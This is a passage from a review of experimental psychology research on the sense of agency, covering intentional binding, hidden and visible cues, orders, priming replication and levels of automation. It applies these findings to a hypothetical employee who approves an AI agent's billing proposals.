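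One null result can't settle the matter, and some sense of agency may have remained in the comparison condition, since 26 per cent is above zero. Gutzeit and colleagues calculated that their data were about seven times more likely if there was no difference than if there was a difference of the size they expected from earlier studies. But they decided on this analysis after seeing the result. They based the expected size on a review by Tanaka and colleagues, which put the average effect in interval-estimation studies at 0.30 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.11 to 0.41. That is a small effect, and most of those studies had the kind of baseline that Gutzeit and colleagues object to.

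The best evidence against a purely causal account of binding comes from hypnosis. *The Power of Suggestion* reports that binding shrank when a posthypnotic suggestion made people experience their own actions as involuntary. A purely causal account has trouble explaining this change, because people still acted and their actions still had their effects. Lush and Dienes propose that binding depends on how precisely people can tell when they acted. People who respond to hypnosis may have poorer access to their own intentions, and therefore a vaguer idea of when they moved. On this view, binding is related to agency only through how well people can tell when they acted.

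Moore, Teufel and colleagues (2013), in *Attribution of Intentional Causation Influences the Perception of Observed Movements*, also found that intention plays a role. People watched movements that caused an effect, and judged the interval between the two to be 542 ms when they took the movement to be intentional and 560 ms when they didn't. This difference, measured in a brain scanner, was small and significant only on a one-sided test, although an earlier run outside the scanner had found a stronger effect. The result is also odd to cite in defence of a measure of one's own agency, because the participants only watched the movements.

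A mathematical model may explain both the binding and the expansion that Haggard and colleagues found. According to *A Bayesian psychophysics model of sense of agency* (2019), people expect an effect to follow its cause after a certain interval, and shift their judgements towards that interval whenever they think that one event caused the other. This shortens the perceived gap when it seems longer than expected and lengthens it when it seems shorter. The results of the clock experiment roughly fit this model. The perceived gap fell from 259 to 198 ms for the key press and rose from 182 to 240 ms for the twitch, so the two ended up closer together. The experiment had only nine participants, so the remaining difference may not mean much.

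A compromise is still possible, in which causation produces binding and one's own action strengthens it. *The developmental profile of temporal binding* (2020) describes the adult evidence for this as mixed, and mentions a study in which children aged 4 to 11 showed about as much binding when a machine started the sequence as when they did.

Recent papers haven't converged on how well binding measures agency. *Human bodies in virtual worlds* (2025), a systematic review, still describes binding as absent or much weaker when people are passive or only watch. *Artificial vibrotactile feedback elicits neural correlates of sense of agency* (2026) calls the reliability of interval estimates unclear. In an experiment with 34 people in *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting* (2026), passive movements shortened the perceived interval more than active ones at delays of 400 and 600 ms. The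 paper concludes that participants had no implicit sense of agency, but the measure could equally have failed, and no result can show such a failure if researchers treat binding as agency by definition.

Applying the measure to individuals is also a problem. *Intentional binding: unintentional artifact?*, a conference abstract, reports that 15 of 35 people in one dataset and 11 of 20 in another had average shifts in the wrong direction for either the action or the outcome, although both groups showed normal binding overall. An employer therefore couldn't use binding to find out which reviewers feel in control.

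The critics have the stronger case overall. Binding is a real effect, and it seems to show that people have linked two events. But researchers can treat a difference in binding as a difference in agency only if the conditions they compare are matched for movement, predictability and attention, and most studies haven't done this. Attention alone can make a large difference. Gutzeit and colleagues describe an experiment in which the clock hand briefly changed colour, and people's time judgements moved towards the colour change, although it had nothing to do with the key or the tone.

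### Whether ratings and binding agree

Ratings and binding seem to measure different things. Dewey and Knoblich tested 78 people and found no significant correlation between binding and the ratings people gave during the same task (0.17, 0.08 and 0.13 at the three delays). Noise in the binding measure probably doesn't fully explain these weak correlations, because binding at one delay correlated with binding at the others at between 0.41 and 0.72. Binding also didn't correlate significantly with sensory attenuation, so the two indirect measures seem to measure different things too.

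Dewey and Knoblich point out that the key so obviously caused the tone that people may have answered the rating question by reasoning instead of reporting a feeling. They also used interval estimation, and the clock method might have given a different result. Their sample was large enough to detect a moderate correlation of 0.3 or more, but could easily have missed a weaker one.

The main evidence on the other side comes from Berberian and colleagues, who had 13 people supervise a simulated aircraft at four levels of automation. As automation increased, people judged the interval between the command and its result to be longer and rated their own causal role lower. The correlation between the two judgments, calculated for each person and then averaged, was −0.84, in the direction expected if both measured agency.

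The two studies are compatible because Dewey and Knoblich compared people with one another, while Berberian and colleagues compared each person with themselves under different conditions. Two measures can both change with automation without measuring the same thing. Each correlation was based on only four points, and anything else that changed steadily with automation would have produced a similar pattern. Workload is an obvious candidate, since people had more to do when they had to work out the new course themselves. Some models of time perception predict that busier people will judge intervals to be shorter, regardless of how much agency they feel.

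In other experiments, ratings and binding have responded differently to the same conditions. Ma, Hommel and Chen (2019), in *Context-induced contrast and assimilation effects in explicit and implicit measures of agency*, gave people either complete control or no control over a virtual hand, and then partial control. Removing a short break between the two phases reversed the effect of the earlier experience on people's ratings, but not its effect on binding. *Influence of voluntary action and outcome valence on the sense of agency* (2023) found that whether an outcome was good or bad changed how much voluntary action affected binding, but did not affect the ratings. In an experiment that Dewey and Knoblich describe, one person started a movement that also moved a second person's hand. Both showed binding, but only the person who started the movement reported a sense of agency.

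That last result raises a concern about using binding to study approvals. A reviewer who goes along with an agent's proposal may be in a similar position to the second person, and binding wouldn't reveal the difference.

*Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism* (2026) argues that weak correlations don't make either measure invalid, because binding may capture the feeling of agency and ratings the judgement. This fits the theory well, and Moore, Middleton and colleagues (2012), in *Exploring implicit and explicit aspects of sense of agency*, found that binding and ratings diverged in a task where actions only sometimes had an effect. But the correlations would also be weak if binding had nothing to do with agency. To show that binding captures the feeling, researchers need evidence that it changes with the feeling when everything else stays the same, and the hypnosis result is the closest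 they have so far.

### When the outcome comes minutes later

Suppose the agent takes ten minutes to update the customer's account after the employee clicks "approve". The clock method wouldn't work, because the hand would go round more than two hundred times in that period. Interval estimation works over longer delays, and Dewey and Knoblich cite reports of binding at up to four seconds, but that is still far short of ten minutes. Limerick and colleagues think binding may not suit tasks with much longer timescales, though they mention a review that suggests binding could extend to such tasks.

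A researcher could ask the employee how long ago the approval seems to have happened, but memory and workload would affect the answer. The researcher would also need a baseline, such as the employee's estimates for similar changes that a colleague had approved. In practice, binding can be measured only for the click, and the dispute about what it means applies there too.

People can rate their agency over an outcome no matter how long after their action it occurs, so ratings are the only established option for the tariff. But delay can be a problem for ratings too. In Dewey and Knoblich's study, people's average confidence that they had caused the tones was 7.0 out of 9 when the tone came after 50 ms, and 5.9 in the task where it came after 200 to 1,200 ms, even though every key press produced a tone in both. The two tasks also differed in other ways. After ten minutes, the employee would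 probably have to work out their rating from the log and what they know about the system. The rating would then be a judgement of agency, which is the right thing to measure if the question is whether they would own up to the mistake, but it can't show how the approval felt.

The answers would therefore depend a good deal on when and how the questions are asked. If the employee rates their part right after the click and again after the customer's call, the difference gives some idea of how much the bad outcome changed their rating. Asking separately about the click, the choice of tariff and the lost discount would keep researchers from mistaking a confident "yes, I clicked" for a sense of responsibility for the loss. An ownership questionnaire could be given at any time, but it would measure how the employee feels about the work, not whether they think they caused the loss.

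If the system applies changes automatically after ten minutes, there may be no click to measure, but the employee could still feel some agency over the result. *Something from nothing* (Weller, Schwarz and colleagues, 2020) reports three experiments showing that people can feel a vivid sense of agency over events they caused by deliberately not acting. That applies to an employee who reads the proposal and decides to let the timer run out, but probably not to one who was at lunch, although the log would look the same for both.

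## Experiments with cues and commands before an action

Researchers can easily produce hidden cues, visible cues and orders in a laboratory with two keys and a few words. Most of the experiments measure a *priming effect*, which is how much people's sense of agency depends on whether a cue matched their next action.

### Measuring a priming effect

Suppose someone is free to press a left or a right key, and the word "left" appears on the screen just beforehand. The cue is compatible if they press the left key and incompatible otherwise. A tone plays after the key press, and they rate how much they caused it. After a few hundred rounds, the experimenter compares their average ratings after compatible and incompatible cues.

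For the comparison to be meaningful, the cue has to come soon enough before the action to affect it, and participants must not consciously see the hidden cues. To hide a cue, the experimenter shows it for a single frame of the screen, about 17 milliseconds, and then covers it with a *mask*, such as a row of Xs, which interrupts the viewer's processing of the word before it reaches consciousness. A visible cue typically stays up for about 200 milliseconds. Some people see cues that others miss, so a careful experimenter also runs an awareness check afterwards, telling participants about the hidden cues, asking them to identify some, and excluding anyone who does better than guessing.

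The experiment also needs rounds without a cue as a baseline. If people rate their agency at 70 after compatible cues and 65 after incompatible ones, researchers can't otherwise tell whether compatible cues raised it, incompatible cues lowered it, or both. Similarly, comparing employees who accept a proposal with those who reject it doesn't show whether those who accept feel less agency than they would have without any proposal.

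Finally, the cue may change the action. If "left" makes people press the left key faster or more often, their ratings may reflect that change rather than the cue itself. When participants choose freely, the experimenter picks the cue, but the participant's choice determines whether the round counts as compatible. People may mostly follow cues when they have no preference of their own, and this lack of preference may be why they feel little agency in those rounds.

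### The I Spy study

In their I Spy study, Wegner and Wheatley tested whether people would feel they had intended something that another person did. Each of 51 students sat opposite a confederate, a member of the research team who posed as another student. The two rested their fingertips on a small board attached to a computer mouse and moved it in slow circles, which steered a pointer over a picture of about fifty small toys. After every 30 seconds or so of movement, the participant heard music, the signal to stop within a few seconds. Both then rated how much they had intended the stop. The participant also heard words through headphones, supposedly as a distraction, some of which named toys in the picture.

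In most rounds, the confederate let the participant decide where to stop. In four rounds, the confederate followed secret instructions to force a stop on a particular toy, such as a swan. The participant heard the word "swan" 30 seconds before the stop, 5 seconds before, 1 second before or 1 second after.

Participants rated the forced stops as 52 per cent intended on average, almost as high as the 56 per cent for the stops they were free to make. They rated forced stops as more intended when the word came 1 or 5 seconds before the stop than when it came 30 seconds before or 1 second after.

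Wegner and Wheatley also checked whether the words had affected where the pointer stopped. In the free rounds, participants stopped an average of 7.60 cm from a toy after hearing its name, and 7.83 cm from it after hearing a word for something not in the picture. The difference wasn't significant, so the words probably hadn't drawn participants' hands towards the toys in the forced rounds either.

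The evidence is weaker than the study's fame suggests. The effect of timing was only modestly significant (F(1,47) = 5.00, p ≈ 0.03). The confederate often failed to force the stop, so each time point had only 27 to 40 usable ratings from the 51 participants, and only eight people had usable ratings at all four. The analysis assumed that ratings were missing at random, which is doubtful because a stop was hard to force when the pointer was far from the toy. The remaining rounds may therefore include too many in which the participant was already moving toward the toy.

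Participants also said afterwards that they had often searched the picture for the toy they heard named. Someone looking for the swan when the pointer lands on it has a reason to feel that they meant to stop there, and may have helped push the pointer to it. The check on the free rounds makes a push less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the words came at different times in those rounds.

In *Against the Illusory Will Hypothesis*, the philosopher Robert Reimer (2020) objects to this interpretation, arguing that the question of how much someone intended a stop is ambiguous. Wegner and Wheatley took it to be about whether the person's thought had caused the movement, but participants may have taken it to be about how much their hand had contributed. Two people were moving the board, each responding to the other's pushes, so neither could tell exactly whose push had stopped it. On this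 reading, participants misjudged their share of a joint action, and the study doesn't show that people experience their thoughts as causes.

Reimer's reading explains well why the ratings for forced and free stops were both close to half. To explain the effect of timing, it needs a further assumption, perhaps that people who have just heard "swan" more readily believe their own hand pushed towards it. Even with that assumption, hearing a word from an outside source would have changed how much of a shared action people claimed as their own. That may be the more relevant finding for the billing employee, who also shares an action with another party.

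### Previewing the result

Other experiments gave people a preview of what was about to happen. In the "helping hands" study by Wegner, Sparrow and Winerman (2004), participants saw another person's hands where their own would normally be. They felt more control over the hands' movements when they heard each movement described in advance. In a study by Aarts, Custers and Wegner (2005), a hidden cue showed people where a movement would stop, and this made them feel more strongly that they had caused it to stop there. A preview therefore seems to have this effect even when people aren't conscious of it.

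Both studies relied on ratings, but *Modulating the sense of agency with external cues* (Moore, Wegner and Haggard, 2009) used intentional binding. Its 25 participants heard a high or low tone, then either pressed a key when they felt like it or kept still while a motor or the experimenter moved their finger. A second tone, also high or low, followed 100, 400 or 700 ms after the movement, and participants estimated the interval between the two. They gave shorter estimates when the second tone matched the first, which suggests a stronger sense of agency. The match made a bigger difference when the motor or the experimenter moved their finger than when they moved it themselves.

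A second experiment, with 24 people, used only imposed movements. The match mattered when the first tone came 1 second before the movement, but not when it came 10 seconds before. Moore and colleagues point out that this agrees with the I Spy study, in which a word also had to come shortly before the stop.

A simpler explanation is that people may register a tone more quickly if they have just heard the same one, so it seems to arrive sooner. This advantage could easily fade within 10 seconds. But this explanation wouldn't account for why the match mattered less for voluntary movements, unless people pay less attention to the tones when they also have to decide when to press.

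All these cues only previewed a result, whereas an AI proposal often also tells people what to do. The billing employee's screen might show "Move to the new tariff. The bill will fall by £8 a month." If previews work the same way outside the laboratory, the second sentence should increase the employee's sense of having caused the lower bill. But the bill would arrive weeks after the preview, and in these experiments a preview lost its effect within 10 to 30 seconds.

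### Hidden arrows

Wenke, Fleming and Haggard (2010) used cues that pointed to an action instead of its result. Chambon and colleagues describe how participants pressed a left or right key in response to an arrow, without knowing that a hidden arrow had come first. A coloured patch then appeared, and its colour depended on whether the key press matched the hidden arrow, so neither the arrow nor the key alone was enough to predict it. At the end of each block, participants said they had more control over the colours that appeared when the hidden arrow had matched their key press.

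People also responded faster after compatible arrows, so they may have noticed that they were doing well and taken this for control. Chambon and Haggard tested this explanation in a later experiment. When there is a longer gap between the mask and the arrow that people respond to, compatible hidden arrows slow people down instead of speeding them up. Participants still felt more control after compatible arrows, although they were slower and made more mistakes. This is good evidence that the feeling of control doesn't come from noticing one's own speed.

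But the effect on agency doesn't always appear. Huys, Edwards and colleagues (2020) ran a similar experiment with 19 patients with functional movement disorders and 19 healthy people, reported in *Modulation of Reaction Times and Sense of Agency via Subliminal Priming*. These patients have movements that feel involuntary to them but share many features with voluntary ones. All participants rated their control over a coloured circle on a scale from 1 to 8.

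People responded faster after compatible hidden arrows, and when they had a free choice, they pressed the key that the arrow pointed to 53.7 per cent of the time, slightly but significantly more than half. Yet their ratings hardly changed. The healthy participants averaged 4.66 after compatible arrows and 4.52 after incompatible ones, and the patients averaged 5.45 and 5.34. Neither group's ratings changed significantly with visible arrows either.

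The healthy participants showed no significant effect either, so the null result can't be explained by the patients' condition. The hidden arrows changed people's speed and choices, so a failure to register them can't explain it either. Huys and colleagues tested people's awareness of the arrows over at least 90 rounds and excluded seven who could see them or detected them too well. With 19 people in each group, the study could still have missed a small effect.

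### The same word, hidden and visible

The experiments most relevant to AI suggestions compared hidden and visible cues. *You should read this!* (Damen, van Baaren and Dijksterhuis, 2014) reports two studies of 20 students each, which *Influencing the Sense of Agency* (Damen, 2015) reprints in full.

Participants watched a row of Xs and pressed a left or right key as soon as it disappeared. Before that, the word "left" or "right" replaced the Xs for 17 or 200 ms. The experimenters told participants not to let any words distract them and to press whichever key they liked. A tone followed, immediately or up to 600 ms later, and participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they felt they had caused it. They believed the computer sometimes produced the tone, although their key press always did.

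The first study included rounds without a cue. The second used a meaningless word, "wotsl", as its baseline.

| Study and type of cue | Compatible | Incompatible | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, hidden word | 69.8 | 65.1 | 69.7 |
| First study, visible word | 63.9 | 70.1 | 69.7 |
| Second study, hidden word | 69.0 | 66.9 | 66.2 |
| Second study, visible word | 64.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |

People felt more agency when they pressed the key named by a hidden word, but less when they could see the word. Damen and colleagues suggest that a hidden word makes the choice go more smoothly, while a visible one makes people aware that they may have followed someone else's idea.

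Compared with the baselines, incompatible hidden words lowered the sense of agency in the first study, whereas compatible ones raised it in the second. The other type of word had no effect in each study. Damen acknowledges that the interpretation of these results depends on which baseline is better, and that participants may have experienced "wotsl" as an incompatible word.

The results for visible words were more consistent. In both studies, people felt less agency than at baseline when they did what the word said, though the difference narrowly missed significance in the second study (p = 0.06). When they did the opposite, they felt about as much agency as at baseline. If approvals work the same way, the billing employee would feel less agency after accepting a proposal than after making the same change unprompted, and the usual amount after rejecting one, without the surge of will that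 Wegner and Wheatley describe.

Following a visible word had a small effect compared with delaying the tone. It lowered the average rating by about 6 points in the first study and 3 in the second, whereas a 600 ms delay lowered it by 26 and 39 points. An employee who never sees the tariff change, and hears about the loss a month later, may therefore lose much more of their sense of agency because of the delay than because the agent had the idea.

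The awareness check in the second study also had weaknesses. It had only 20 rounds, and participants could answer "unclear" as well as "left" or "right". Damen and colleagues counted a score of up to 50 per cent as guessing, but people who often chose "unclear" could score below that even if they had seen a few of the words. Still, any hidden words that participants did see should have pushed the ratings in the same direction as the visible words, and the hidden words pushed them in the opposite direction.

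A more serious problem is that participants determined which rounds were compatible by choosing whether to follow the visible word. In the first study, they followed it 64 per cent of the time, so it influenced their choice. They may have followed it mainly when they didn't care which key they pressed. This explanation is less likely in the second study, where they followed the word 51 per cent of the time. However, that average could also have resulted from some people tending to follow the words and others tending to defy them.

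The instruction not to be distracted by the words may also have contributed, because pressing the key that a word named could have felt like a lapse. An employee with an AI agent, by contrast, is supposed to use its proposals, and following a good one may feel like doing the job properly. The words also gave no reasons, and were as likely to be "left" as "right". Damen and colleagues leave open whether such cues work like real suggestions, such as a friend's advice to avoid the soup in the cafeteria.

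Visible cues may not always lower the sense of agency, either. Sidarus and Haggard (2016) found that visible arrows increased it when they pointed to the correct response. Damen and colleagues explain the difference by saying that an arrow is just a symbol, whereas a word on a screen seems to come from another agent, the computer. If they are right, the effect of a suggestion depends on how much the software seems to have wishes of its own. An AI agent that writes "I recommend moving this customer" would then lower the employee's sense of agency more than a highlighted row in a table. However, the two kinds of experiment also differed in whether people had a free choice, so the comparison is only suggestive.

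### Words during an action

*Time for Action* (Damen, van Baaren and Dijksterhuis, 2020) tested whether visible cues affect binding as well as ratings, in three studies of 50 students each. Participants held down a mouse button to inflate an on-screen balloon, which burst after 2.5, 3 or 3.5 seconds, and then estimated how long this had taken. Two seconds before the burst, a recorded voice said "press" or "stop", which they had been asked not to let influence them. The word came after they had started pressing, so it couldn't have affected how they chose or prepared the action.

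In the first study, participants judged the interval to be 3.059 seconds on average after "press" and 3.013 seconds after "stop". If a longer estimate means less agency, they felt less agency when the voice told them to do what they were already doing. In the second study, participants only watched the computer inflate the balloon, and the word made no significant difference (3.119 and 3.111 seconds).

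Damen and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on acting. To show this, they would need the difference in the first study to be reliably larger than the one in the second. They report very strong evidence that it was (F = 107). But the separate differences of 46 ms (F = 8.5) and 8 ms (F = 0.3) imply an F of only about 3.5 for this comparison, which falls just short of significance.

The third study added an unrelated word, "swim", to test whether "press" lowers agency, "stop" raises it, or both. The published figures support two different answers. The paper lists each word's average estimate at each of the three intervals and its overall mean. The overall means match the averages of the interval estimates in the first two studies but not in the third.

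| Word in the third study | Average of the three separate figures | Overall mean as published |
|---|---|---|
| "Press" (compatible) | 3.044 s | 3.066 s |
| "Stop" (opposing) | 3.002 s | 2.909 s |
| "Swim" (unrelated) | 2.931 s | 2.990 s |

The paper's text follows the published means, according to which people gave the shortest estimates after "stop", so an opposing cue increased their agency. According to the separate figures, people gave the shortest estimates after "swim", so "stop" and "press" both reduced agency, "press" slightly more. Swapping two labels would put the words in the same order, but the numbers would still differ.

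The separate figures look more plausible in one respect, because they put the gap between "press" and "stop" at 43 ms, close to the 46 ms in the first study, while the published means put it at 157 ms. But a similar experiment in Damen's thesis, with 31 students, gave the same order as the published means, although the difference between "stop" and "swim" wasn't significant (p = 0.16). Damen and colleagues have made their data available, so other researchers could resolve the discrepancy.

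So far, there is little reason to think that opposing cues increase people's sense of agency. They didn't raise the ratings above baseline in 2014 either. In both versions of the figures, compatible cues lower the sense of agency relative to opposing ones.

The balloon task also resembles a suggestion less than the choice between two keys does. Participants had only one thing to do and had to keep doing it, so they could not accept or reject what the voice said. The closest equivalent in the billing department would be an "approve this" message that appeared when the employee's finger was already on the button.

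### Orders

Damen's thesis includes three experiments on orders, which, unlike cues, people have to follow. In the first, 26 students sat between two confederates and pressed a left or right key to produce a tone. Sometimes a confederate said "left" or "right", and the student had to obey. Students rated their agency over the tone at about 66 out of 100 when they obeyed and 72 when they chose for themselves. In the second, run online, 47 people judged the interval between the key press and the tone to be 852 ms after an order and 798 ms after a free choice. A longer judged interval indicates weaker binding, so both measures suggested less agency under orders.

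The response times make it even harder to explain the effect of orders by how easy the choice was. Students in the first experiment took about 0.9 seconds to respond to an order and 1.35 seconds without one, but these differences in speed didn't predict differences in their ratings.

The third experiment tested whether people feel less agency because an order takes away their choice. Some orders named a key, while others just said "press" and left the choice of key to the participant. The 29 participants' agency ratings averaged 56.3 after specific orders, 57.6 after unspecific ones and 60.8 without an order. Damen concludes that receiving an order lowers the sense of agency, whether or not the order removes a choice. If so, even a "decision due" reminder could slightly reduce the employee's sense of agency, although it would leave the decision to them.

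That conclusion is probably too strong, because a small experiment that finds no significant difference between two kinds of order doesn't show that they have the same effect. Barlas and Obhi (2013) found stronger binding when people had more actions to choose from, which suggests that choice does matter. An approval screen with several possible tariffs might therefore preserve more of the employee's sense of agency than one with only "approve" and "reject".

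*Coercion changes the sense of agency in the human brain* (Caspar, Christensen and colleagues, 2016) studied key presses that could harm another person as well as make a tone. Participants could take money from the other person or give them a mildly painful electric shock, sometimes by choice and sometimes on the experimenter's orders. When they acted on orders, they judged the interval between their key press and the tone to be longer, and their brains responded less strongly to the tone. This experiment is closer to Milgram's than Damen's are, but its result depends on binding as a measure of agency.

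*When robots tell you what to do* (Barlas, 2019) compared instructions from a person and a humanoid robot. People showed less binding and reported less control when they followed instructions than when they chose freely, and it made little difference who gave the instructions. So people's sense of agency seems to weaken even when the orders come from a machine. But the robot told people which key to press, whereas an employee can refuse a tariff change that an AI agent proposes.

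In three experiments, Damen found that people felt more agency over the result when a confident, low-pitched voice told them what to do than when a hesitant, high-pitched one did. They also felt more when the experimenter was in the room than when they heard a recording. Milgram's theory would suggest the opposite, that a more authoritative instructor lowers agency further. These findings don't contradict the other experiments, because Damen compared one kind of instruction with another rather than with free choice. If they extend to text, an AI agent that sounds confident could leave the employee with a stronger sense of agency than one that hedges, regardless of which is more often right.

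### Does priming replicate?

Priming has a bad reputation because of *social priming*, in which brief exposure to words or ideas is supposed to change complex behaviour some time later. In a famous experiment, people walked more slowly down a corridor after reading words associated with old age. Doyen, Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment with automatic timing in *Behavioral Priming* (2012) and did not find the effect. In a second experiment, primed participants walked more slowly only when the experimenters expected them to.

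Another well-known claim, from Dijksterhuis and van Knippenberg, was that people answer more general-knowledge questions correctly after thinking about professors. O'Donnell and colleagues (2018) coordinated a replication across more than twenty laboratories and found essentially no effect. Dijksterhuis is also a co-author of Damen's priming studies.

The failures of social priming are not a good reason to doubt that a hidden arrow can affect a key press, because brief motor priming is a different kind of effect. The cue comes within about a second of the action and points directly to one of the possible responses. Each person also goes through many rounds with both kinds of cue, so differences between people matter much less. Hidden arrows sped up compatible responses in the experiments by Wenke and colleagues and by Huys and colleagues.

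Whether a cue also affects the sense of agency is less certain. Chambon and colleagues report that later experiments, including one in a brain scanner, reproduced Wenke and colleagues' result. Damen and colleagues also found it in both of their 2014 studies, but Huys and colleagues did not. Huys's team included Haggard, who had worked on the original finding, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain the failure to reproduce it.

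The results of these studies are also odd if ease of choosing raises agency. In the experiment by Huys and colleagues, the hidden cues changed people's speed and choices but not their ratings. In the experiments by Damen and colleagues, the hidden cues changed people's ratings without significantly changing their choices. People were also no faster after compatible cues than after incompatible ones, though having to wait for the Xs to disappear before pressing may have concealed a difference in speed. A larger experiment that measured speed, choices and ratings, with both kinds of baseline, could show whether the effects on action and agency are connected.

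Some experiments on agency are closer to social priming than to motor priming. Dijksterhuis, Preston and colleagues (2008) reported that hidden words for other agents, such as "God" or "computer", made people less likely to think they had caused an event. Unlike motor primes, these words don't suggest a particular response, so the good record of motor priming lends this result little support. It would be risky to conclude from it that a small AI logo in the corner of a screen makes employees feel less responsible.

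The effect of visible cues doesn't depend on unconscious influence. People see the word, know whether they followed it, and judge their own part accordingly. The replication problems of social priming are therefore little evidence for or against this effect. The main concern is that researchers have tested so few people. The evidence from ratings after a free choice comes from forty students tested by one research group. In the study by Huys and colleagues, healthy participants who could see the arrows showed a slight difference in the opposite direction (4.92 after compatible arrows and 4.65 after incompatible ones), but it was not significant.

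## Experiments in which a machine helps or acts

In the experiments with cues and commands, people still pressed every key themselves. In the experiments in this section, software did part of the action too, by nudging a pointer, steering an aircraft or carrying out an instruction. Several found that people's sense of agency fell roughly in line with their share of the work, but in others people felt more in control when the machine did more.

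### Help with a movement

A machine takes over least when it only corrects a movement that the person is already making. Coyle describes an experiment of this kind, which he and four colleagues first published in 2012. People used a mouse to hit targets on a screen as quickly and accurately as they could. The computer helped by pulling the pointer towards the targets, at four levels that ranged from no help to unmistakable help. A beep followed each hit after a random delay, and people estimated the delay.

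Judging by these estimates, people kept their sense of agency up to a certain level of help and lost some of it beyond that, even though the computer had correctly worked out which target they wanted and helped them hit it. Coyle suggests there may be a "sweet spot" where help improves people's performance without much reducing their sense of agency.

This result fits poorly with the view that people feel agency whenever they get the result they wanted. It fits the comparator model better, since a strong pull moves the pointer in ways that the brain didn't predict from its command to the hand. It also fits Wegner and Wheatley's exclusivity condition, because people could see a second cause of the movement. The experiment can't separate these explanations, since the strongest help was also the most obvious. Easier pointing also left people with less to do, which may lengthen time estimates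 regardless of how much control people feel.

*What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* reviews several experiments in which a computer's help increased people's sense of agency. In one, people steered a dot that responded to their commands only after a delay, which made the game very hard. They felt more agency when the computer ignored their wrong commands and carried out only the right ones than when it carried out all of them. In a similar experiment, help increased people's sense of agency even when the experimenters had told them that the computer was responsible for their better results. In a third, people followed a moving target with a joystick, and both their accuracy and their sense of agency rose with the level of automation.

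People in these experiments felt more in control even though they had less control, probably because they were doing better. Help seems to raise the sense of agency when it turns failure into visible success. The players of the delayed game kept failing until the computer filtered their commands, whereas someone with a mouse will usually hit the target eventually, with or without gravity.

The kind of help matters too. The same review describes a semi-automatic system that blended the operator's path with an ideal one. People performed better than when they steered by hand and felt almost as much agency. But their sense of agency dropped sharply when the system helped them towards the goal instead of along the path. An agent that fills in the account number on a form the billing employee is completing resembles help along the path, while one that picks the tariff is closer to help towards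 the goal. The employee also can't see the result improving from moment to moment, as the players could.

### Automation in steps

Berberian and colleagues went further by letting the machine take over whole stages of a task. Their 13 participants worked at a French aerospace laboratory but had no particular expertise in controlling aircraft. Each supervised a simulated plane on a fixed route. When another aircraft blocked the way, the system always detected the conflict. The participant or the system then had to choose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and engage it with a button. The level of automation determined who did which of these steps.

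| Level | Chooses the heading | Sets it on the wheel | Presses "engage" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person | Person | Person |
| 2 | System | Person | Person |
| 3 | System | System | Person |
| 4 | System | System | System |

After 750, 1,500 or 2,250 ms, a message showed whether the manoeuvre had resolved the conflict, and people estimated the delay on a scale from 0 to 3 seconds. They did this nine times at each level. At the end of each level, they rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

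As automation increased, the estimates rose (F(3,36) = 26.2) and the ratings fell (F(3,36) = 46.2). Both effects were large for such a small experiment, and the differences between all pairs of levels were significant.

Level 3 is the closest any of these experiments comes to the billing employee's job. The system has worked out what to do and prepared it, but nothing happens until a person presses a button. People at this level felt they had caused less than when they turned the wheel themselves, but more than when they only watched. Unlike someone giving an approval, they had no "reject" button, and their role was not to judge the decision.

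The time estimates are less convincing than the ratings. At level 4 nobody pressed anything, so people judged the time from a green light and a sound to the message. Comparing level 4 with the other levels therefore compares sitting still with moving, which is the problem Gutzeit and colleagues identified. Comparisons among the first three levels don't have this problem, because the interval always ran from the same button press to the same message. Berberian and colleagues reasonably conclude that what people did before the press affected how they perceived the time after it.

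It is unclear whether agency explains this result. Automation made a significant difference only at the two longer delays, not at 750 ms, whereas in the clock experiment by Haggard and colleagues, binding was strongest at the shortest delay and weakened as the delay grew. Berberian and colleagues propose that each task has its own "window of opportunity" for binding, which depends on the delays people expect from the machine. A simpler possibility is that automation changed how fast time seemed to pass. An internal clock that runs 10 per cent fast gains 75 ms over the shortest delay and 225 ms over the longest, so the effect would be hardest to detect at the shortest delay, where the experiment found no significant difference. Workload could alter the clock in this way, but the work was over when the interval began, so its effect would have to persist.

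People's ratings may have fallen at higher levels of automation simply because they had done less. Berberian and colleagues note that the ratings matched what people had actually done. The lower ratings are therefore not evidence that automation distorts people's sense of agency. To show a distortion, an experiment would have to find that people claimed less than they had contributed, and this one had no independent measure of their contribution.

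Automation does not always lower people's sense of agency. *Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions* (2022) reports an obstacle-avoidance task in which people sometimes chose the direction freely and sometimes had to follow the system's choice. They had a stronger sense of agency when the system chose. The paper attributes this to the mental effort the system saved them, which is close to what selection fluency predicts. In the aircraft task, the first thing automation did was also to take over the decision, but there it weakened the sense of agency.

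Performance could explain the contradiction, because people in the obstacle task also did better with the system's help. Driving studies suggest something similar. According to *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, drivers in a simulator felt less agency with assistance than when they drove manually, but drivers in another experiment kept a strong sense of agency as long as the automation matched their intentions and drove well. If this is right, people's sense of agency depends less on the level of automation than on whether the machine does what they already wanted to do and whether they can see that it's working.

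### Machines as partners

An autopilot takes over parts of one person's task. Other experiments present the machine as a second participant with its own role, which is how companies tend to present AI agents.

Obhi and Hall published two such experiments in 2011. In the first, pairs of people pressed buttons to start a tone, one leading and the other following. The leader claimed to have caused the tone and the follower reported less responsibility, but binding was about as strong in both. Obhi and Hall concluded that the pair had formed a shared identity and experienced the action as something "we" did. In the second experiment, a computer replaced one of the people. Didion and colleagues report that Obhi and Hall did not find the same binding with the computer, although people judged that they had caused the tone when the experimenters told them they had.

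*Modulations of one's sense of agency during human–machine interactions* found that a machine's appearance also matters. Its 28 participants shared a reaction-time task with another person, a full humanoid robot or a bare servomotor. Their time estimates suggested that they felt much less agency over both their own and their partner's actions when the partner was the motor. In *Observed non-humanoid robot actions induce vicarious agency when perceived as social actors*, Pascolini, Bayliss and colleagues report a related effect in people who watched a simple toy robot act. The observers showed binding for the robot's actions when they saw it as a social actor, but not when they saw it as an object.

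A more carefully matched experiment casts doubt on the evidence above that a machine has to seem like someone before people can share agency with it. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency in embodied joint action*, tested 46 students in pairs and analysed the data of 41. Each student held a motorised arm that moved a cursor and pushed back against the hand, so that pressing a virtual button felt like pressing a real one. A tone followed after 300, 500 or 700 ms, and the students estimated the delay.

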